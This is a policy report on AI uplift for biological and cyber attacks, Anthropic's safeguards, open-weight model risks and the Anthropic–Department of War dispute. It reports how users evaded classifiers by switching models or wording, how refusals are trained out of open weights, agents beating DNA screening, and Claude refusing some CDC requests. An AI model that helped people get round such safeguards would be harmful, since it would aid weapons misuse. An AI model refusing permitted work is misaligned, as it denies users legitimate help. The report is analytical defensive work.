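Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance: whether participants completed the three core tasks. AI made no detectable difference on that measure, but other results suggested a benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

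Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have somewhat reduced beginners' chance of success or more than doubled it, though a modest improvement is most likely. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis afterwards.

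Small gains could compound over a long project. If an attack had five independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the overall chance would rise almost sixfold. The trial showed no sign of compounding, since the estimated multiplier for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, slightly lower than for a single task.

The trial was also too small for the completion rates it observed. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the observed rates, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, an 80 percent chance would have required more than 300 people in each group. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not provide a very large benefit, but poor evidence that they provided none.

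Participants also had an easier job than an attacker would. The laboratory was ready for them, the materials were in stock, and they did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker could study at night, which the trial's rules forbade, and would now have better models. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the two funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board. It could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

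### Why test scores did not carry over

In the written tests, the model receives expert questions in expert language. A beginner has to work out what to ask and then recognise wrong answers. In the trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

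Some of what participants needed to know was easier to learn by seeing it than by reading about it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

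Better models may fix some of these problems quickly. An incorrect DNA sequence is an error in work done on a computer, and the agents in ABC-Bench already outperformed experts at designing DNA. But progress in teaching a nervous beginner to work without contaminating a sample may depend more on video or augmented reality than on models with higher test scores.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Fivefold is well outside the interval that Hong and colleagues estimated, so such a result would be hard to attribute to chance.

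A trial's results also depend on who takes part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also need less help to become dangerous. A government would learn more from a trial in which biology graduates used current models to try to complete a harmless project from beginning to end than from another trial with beginners.

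### Developers' own studies

AI companies can study a model before anyone else has access to it, but their trials tend to be small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of uplift, meaning how much AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, and no evidence of uplift in a later laboratory trial with eight people. But in a 2025 planning exercise, it measured an uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The results of a separate laboratory pilot with ten people tended to favour AI assistance, but the pilot was far too small to be conclusive.

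In 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

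The improvement matters less than the averages suggest, because a protocol with four fatal errors still fails, as one with seven does. Results from small groups are also erratic. In an earlier round, biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the later group using its successor, although the earlier group had four days to use their 16 hours and the later group had three. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out, because it is hard for experts.

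In a June 2026 exercise, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, but two of the three teams without one outperformed all the teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

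With only six teams, luck or one unusually good biologist could explain the ranking, and nobody tested the designs in a laboratory. The exercise still suggests that a model can sometimes substitute for rare expertise, at least in design work. A related trial with a harmful goal was more reassuring, because all five teams produced plans with critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the few specialists a group would need to develop a new kind of biological weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

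### The argument over hands-on expertise

In 2024, researchers at RAND had teams plan a notional biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a language model and those of teams with only the internet. Sceptics put most weight on the practical work of an attack, because even a better plan would need someone with hands-on expertise to carry it out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attack failed.

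Anthropic has replied that AI, unlike a website, can act as an assistant. A sufficiently advanced model could answer questions as they come up, including when a procedure goes wrong, and pass on knowledge that people would otherwise learn only from a colleague.

The wet-laboratory trial supports the sceptics on the main point, since participants had this kind of assistance available and hardly anyone finished. But it also weakens one of their assumptions, because more than half of the beginners managed to grow cells with the internet alone, and experts had expected that task to depend heavily on tacit skill. AI also seemed to help most with that task. Participants had much more trouble with a task that required accurate work on DNA sequences, which is the sort of work at which AI is improving fastest. Hands-on skill is a real barrier, but the barrier may not stay as high as it was in 2025.

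### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic had to decide which safeguards to use for Claude Opus 4 before the laboratory trial had started. In May 2025 it released the model with a stronger set, called AI Safety Level 3, while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards if a model reached a threshold of dangerous ability, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. The company had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them anyway because it expected a later model to come closer to the threshold.

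The safeguards were narrow. Classifiers monitored conversations in real time and blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they were not meant to block single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that repeatedly get past the safeguards. To protect the model's weights from theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large, these limits give the company more time to notice a theft.

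Acting when a risk cannot be ruled out reverses the usual burden of proof. Suppose safeguards cost $1 for every $1,000 of expected harm they would prevent if the model really did help attackers. They would be worth having if the chance that the model helped attackers was above 0.1 percent, and no existing trial could lower the estimate of that chance so far. An adequate laboratory trial would need hundreds of people and several months. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, by which time there were newer models.

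The problem with this reasoning is that it can justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about policies built on unreliable probabilities. Anthropic's decision is easier to defend because the safeguards were less disruptive than withholding the model, and because the company could relax them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. However, classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions.

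In hindsight, Opus 4 may not have needed the safeguards introduced in May 2025. It was one of the models that beginners used, without classifiers, in the laboratory trial. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. But the safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit to novices. Starting early also gave Anthropic about a year of experience with its classifiers before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

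By 2026, Anthropic had become more concerned. It judged that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including abilities they could not find anywhere else. It therefore restricted a wide range of biological research on the public model and began offering fuller access to vetted scientists. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows that Anthropic still had extra safeguards for biology in September.

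### Research that nobody could classify

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and did not accuse any of them of intending harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate and chose to be cautious.

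In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute would have carried out the proposed research, which aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform also began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

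A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked this work, so the researcher used weaker models, which mostly helped with data analysis and study design. In another case, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same findings could help someone trying to strengthen one.

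The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can be used to develop painkillers as well as poisons. The classifier hardly intervened in these cases, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known mass-casualty weapons. One of these researchers told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports.

None of this shows that AI has helped anyone build a weapon. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that novices are only part of the problem. Scientists at a state laboratory may already have the skill, materials and means of testing that a beginner lacks, so even modest help with planning could save them real time.

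Anthropic concluded that developers can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only to users they have vetted. Vetting would probably work better than guessing a stranger's intentions from one question, but it would also exclude many honest scientists, especially those in certain countries or without a well-known institution.

### Specialised biological tools

Besides chatbots, scientists use specialised AI tools trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that 23 percent of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that most of those are fully open source. Of 375 tools in a survey they cite, only 3 percent had any safeguards. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that coding agents are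 making such safeguards easier to remove, while the computing power used to train the leading tools grows two- to fourfold each year.

These tools mainly help people who already know some biology, because a user has to understand the output and then make the molecule. A general-purpose agent could lower that barrier by running the tool and explaining the results. A policy that covered only chatbots would miss the combination of agent and tool.

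### What a policy would have to cover outside the model

Criminal law already forbids biological weapons, but punishing the attacker does little good once a contagious disease is spreading. Prevention has to work at the points where an attacker needs something physical, whichever AI model gave the advice.

Companies that make DNA to order are one such point, because they can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A policy would have to require this of every supplier, since an attacker will look for one that does not check. The policy should also cover machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Screening should have been compulsory by early 2025, when models began to outperform virologists on written tests.

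Screening has to improve along with AI. Liu and colleagues found that agents beat the median expert at getting past it, and in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 sometimes succeeded, but not reliably. Regulators would need to test screening regularly with current models and keep the details of any weakness confidential until suppliers have fixed it. Checking customers would help when sequence checks miss a new design because it doesn't resemble anything on a list.

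Any decision to restrict a specialised tool has to come before release, since nobody can recall a tool once it is openly available. A policy could require developers to assess each tool's potential for misuse and limit access to the few most dangerous ones. It could also restrict the most sensitive training data. Most tools would need no restriction, and restricting them all would slow medical research for little gain in safety.

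Public health is the last defence and the slowest to build. Governments need laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar disease early, stocks of protective equipment, and the capacity to develop and make vaccines quickly. These measures take years to put in place, so governments cannot wait for a trial to find a fivefold uplift before starting. The measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth paying for even if the sceptics are right about AI.

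## Open-weight models: release that cannot be recalled

Account checks, monitoring and classifiers work only while the developer runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model, alter it and run it in private. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that one company kept behind safeguards could soon be available without them.

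### What a developer gives up

When Anthropic caught people hacking with Claude, it closed their accounts. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot see what people ask the model or cut off their access. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that the developer can no longer strengthen a weak safeguard or withdraw the model.

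Developers train refusals into a model's weights, but further training can undo them. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says this costs a few thousand dollars at most. He also says that Hugging Face already hosts about 15,000 altered models that should refuse nothing, so users often don't need to do the training themselves.

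The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, total 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so they fit on one hard drive. Because running a model of that size takes much more expensive hardware, many customers use a hosting company. Hosting companies can monitor their customers, but a well-funded group can avoid this by running the model itself.

### The gap between open and closed models

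*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model on the market first reached a given score on a common index to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had been released.

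Other measurements give longer gaps. They include those in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and those by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Who measured | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 175 days at release |
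| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Raschka's estimate of 64 days gives about four months, which is the low end of AISI's range for hacking.

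The gap between closed and open models is roughly the time defenders have to prepare, if they learn of a dangerous ability when a closed model first shows it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. With a gap of four to seven months, open models would match its hacking ability between early August and early November. AISI warned that open models might not repeat such a large jump on schedule. But Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix shows where to look, but it shortens the time defenders have to install the fix.

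Four months is a short time. The PHP fix took two months, and four weeks after its release more than half of the exposed servers still lacked it. Vaccine capacity and DNA screening take years to build, so in biology a four-month gap helps only if governments have already started building them.

Developers can give defenders earlier warning by telling them about an ability while still testing the model internally. Otherwise, defenders should plan for the short end of the range, because a hospital that relies on the six-month average may be unprepared if attackers reach it in the fourth month.

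### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, offered Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. It did the same in the autumn with K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4 percent) and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2 percent). On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, it scored 70 percent and beat both, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

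The British and American institutes tested K3's hacking abilities while Moonshot still controlled access to it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In one, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

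K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, weakly protected organisations, of which there are many. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The institutes published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later, as planned. The public evaluation gave defenders advance notice, but it didn't give anyone the power to delay the release.

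Moonshot did more with K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the filtering. Filtering therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but K3.1 Pro still solved four out of five and outperformed K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account frank and unusual for a model launch.

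### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain why the gap is short. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

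Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. How much it matters is less clear. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but that this falls far short of explaining K3, which was also the largest open model so far.

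Distillation affects safety because a developer can copy only what the stronger model outputs for its customers. If a closed model's safeguards block most advanced hacking, developers who distill it will get few examples of it to train on. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain K3's poor results at hacking. If so, safeguards on closed models also protect people from open ones, but this protection will weaken as Chinese developers do more reinforcement learning, which can teach a skill without any examples from Claude.

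### How an AI-enabled terror attack might happen

Casper co-authored a 2026 "pre-mortem" study by Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, which assumes that a disaster has happened and works backwards to its likely causes. The researchers counted an incident as a major AI-enabled terror attack if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They chose these figures because some laws on frontier AI use similar ones.

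According to the study, such an attack would probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. An attacker would have to trick a closed model into helping. With an open-weight model, the attacker could use it as released, train it to remove its refusals or improve a harmful skill, or download a version that someone else had altered.

This leaves out only well-protected closed models, so the prediction is effectively that good safeguards work. Casper recommends limiting what a model learns about dangerous subjects, training it thoroughly to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring both conversations and users. He thinks a developer who does all this to the current standard would miss very few harmful actions. That is probably too optimistic for hacking, since the spies who used Claude in 2025 split their attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. But the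 comparison with open models still holds, because their developers cannot monitor conversations or users at all.

Casper expects credible risks within months or a year or two, if they do not exist already. He thought an open model might match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas 2026, if open models lag by six months. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research. A pre-mortem can find weak points in a defence, but it cannot show how likely an attack is. Casper says the researchers hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened, to speed up informed discussion of how to prevent another.

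### Whether governments could still restrain AI

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, asks whether governments could still stop or slow AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. His answer depends on how many specialised chips it takes to train a model and how many to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors could find in large data centres, but running the finished model may take only a few.

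Governments could therefore limit dangerous training much more easily than dangerous use. If a developer released a model that could cause a catastrophe, or help build another that could, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips everywhere. Barnett rates such a release as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, though he adds that the spread might become effectively irreversible if it went far enough.

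Better training methods make the problem worse. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today could be matched by an equally long run on ten of the same chips after about six years at the slower rate, or less than two at the faster one. Since nobody can tell when restraint will become impossible, he recommends acting early, while the burden is still relatively small.

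Narayanan and Kapoor see the same falling costs as a reason to prefer resilience. Barnett's argument is stronger for a government that wants to keep its options open for a few years than for one that wants permanent control. It also applies to models whose weights are never published, because he thinks other states could not verify that a developer had deleted every copy of a dangerous model it had trained.

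### The case for openness

Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internals, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later. AISI uses open-weight models in some of its safety research. Højmark and colleagues could retrain gpt-oss-120b to study reward-seeking because OpenAI had released its weights. Wijk and colleagues could not experiment on the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

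Open models also increase competition. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. In AISI's simulated attacks, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. Lower prices help both businesses and criminals. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objects to making safety depend on an extreme concentration of power, in Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Meta benefits commercially from this position, but the worry is reasonable after a year in which one company and one government decided who could use Mythos.

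For poorer countries and small language communities, the main benefit of open-weight models is access that nobody can withdraw. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Some dependence remains, and Meinhardt and Nong (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that wide use of Chinese models may change which countries others rely on for technology. But a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a dispute with China or the United States.

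The argument that open models help defenders has the best recent example. Hugging Face fell back on GLM-5.2 during the July intrusion, when it could not use the best American models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Moonshot says open models also let more organisations inspect old software that outsiders ignore, but this helps only organisations that have someone to do the work, which many hospitals do not.

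Not all of these benefits require the most capable models. The cassava model fits on a phone, and a strict rule for the few strongest systems would not affect it. There is a stronger case for access to weights near the frontier for research on dangerous behaviour and defence against skilled attackers. For some of these uses, vetted access to a closed model would be enough if the developer could not withdraw that access arbitrarily.

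### The test of marginal risk

Supporters of openness often propose judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with the internet, existing models and other tools. This test is sensible because a model that only provides information available in a library adds little danger, and banning it would sacrifice its benefits with little gain in safety. The laboratory trial of beginners in biology made a similar comparison, between using AI with the internet and using the internet alone.

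The risk added by an open-weight release should be measured against what attackers can actually use. Moonshot says that it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, an open model that equals the best closed one adds no capability. But an attacker who uses the closed model has to get past its filters and risks losing the account, so an equally capable open model without those obstacles can help attackers a great deal.

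Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each new open model raises the expected harm by 10 percent. Each release would look acceptable, yet after ten of them the expected harm would be about 2.6 times the original level. A developer can fairly reply that a competitor would have released a similar model anyway, which is a reason for one company not to hold back alone. It is a weaker argument against a rule for all developers, which should account for the combined effect of their releases.

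### Filtering and staged release

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove the refusals. Filtering should work best where the danger depends on specialised facts, as in parts of virology, and Casper recommends it there. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming, which probably explains why K3.1 Pro lost less than ten percentage points.

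Someone with the right material could also train the ability back in, or give the model documents to read while it works. Filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out. It also makes the model less useful to legitimate users, such as vaccine developers who need information about dangerous viruses.

In a staged release, the developer first runs the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use and cancel the release of the weights if something goes wrong. Moonshot already does this, but for K3 the stage lasted only 11 days. The institutes completed a preliminary evaluation in a week, using a limited set of tests. Waiting several months would allow proper testing and give defenders time to make repairs.

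The delay would hurt developers with few chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Chinese companies gain computing power when outside hosts run their models, which the hosts can do only once they have the weights. A fixed delay could also protect sales of closed models, so it should apply only to models that tests show have dangerous abilities.

Licences offer more limited control. Companies that sell access to K3.1 Pro as a service and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such agreements could require large hosts to monitor use, though criminals who run the model themselves would ignore them.

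### What a policy must do before the weights are public

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights has to choose what to leave out of the data before training, because removing knowledge from a finished model is much less reliable. Policy should therefore require developers of frontier models to declare any such plan and assess the dangerous subjects before the main training run.

Testing should assume a capable attacker. Evaluators need to remove the model's refusals, train it further on harmful tasks, connect it to tools and measure what it can do. A test of K3 through Moonshot's servers could not show all of this. Evaluators should also compare the result with what attackers can already use, including earlier open models. Someone independent of the developer must have the authority to postpone the release, and for K3 that authority had to exist before 27 July 2026.

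Business Standard reports that the Trump administration, by contrast, told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Exempting small models would make sense, but exempting the most capable ones means the government won't test releases that nobody can correct later.

A national law cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, and people everywhere can download them. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of some AI technology for making malware, so Beijing has shown some interest in limiting what leaves the country. Until the main AI powers agree on common tests, other governments have about four months after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model to repair the most important software and give poorly funded defenders the tools to protect themselves.

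## Governments as users: the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Governments write the rules on AI, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies also use frontier models. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not lift two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The dispute was about who may set such limits. It also raised a harder problem for safety policy, because a model that always obeys its user gives no protection against misuse by that user.

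### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

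That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude either as too dangerous to use or as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

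The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it had no technical way to enforce the limits once Claude was running on military systems.

### The government's measures

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March, because a different court reviews designations under each law.

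The government kept working with Anthropic despite the designation. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that justified it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the military continued to use Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. Lin took such dealings as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. They are weaker evidence than she suggests, since a department at war might keep using a tool it distrusts until it has a replacement.

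OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In May, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks.

In June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* summarises. It requires agencies to buy from several suppliers and to ensure that nobody, "commercial or otherwise", can disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on without prior approval. It also orders a new directive on autonomy in weapons and rules out unlawful surveillance of Americans. The ban on unlawful surveillance does not address Anthropic's concern, which was about surveillance that existing law allows.

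### Two courts and two laws

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court reasoned that the financial harm to one company weighed less than the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

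| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must have a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
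| Result | Designation struck down and permanently blocked | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Much of the split comes from the difference in wording, which Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts also drew different conclusions from much the same facts. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a model already in military use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin thought the only reason left for the government's action was its dislike of a critic. The Washington majority thought the exclusion was justified because Anthropic trains each new version and the department cannot keep using an old one for ever.

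Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two events that persuaded the majority that Claude might fail during an operation. Both look like weak evidence in Lin's account. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. The appeals court, however, had to decide only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and it deferred to the government on national security.

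In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the 2018 law covers subversive and deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). She warned that any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That is a serious problem whichever reading of the law is right, because it gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about dangers they see.

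*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but not out of the rest of the government. In Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael insists that Anthropic is still a risk and says the department does not use Claude for "war activities".

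### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is democratic. Voters elect the president, not Amodei, so a private company should not have a veto over lawful defence. The government's practical argument is that a commander needs to know a tool will work. Michael claims that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, a requirement that would be unworkable in battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

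Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. A better model might one day remove that objection. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, however, grows stronger as models improve, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered. An agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records but lack the staff to read them. A model could combine those records into a profile of every citizen.

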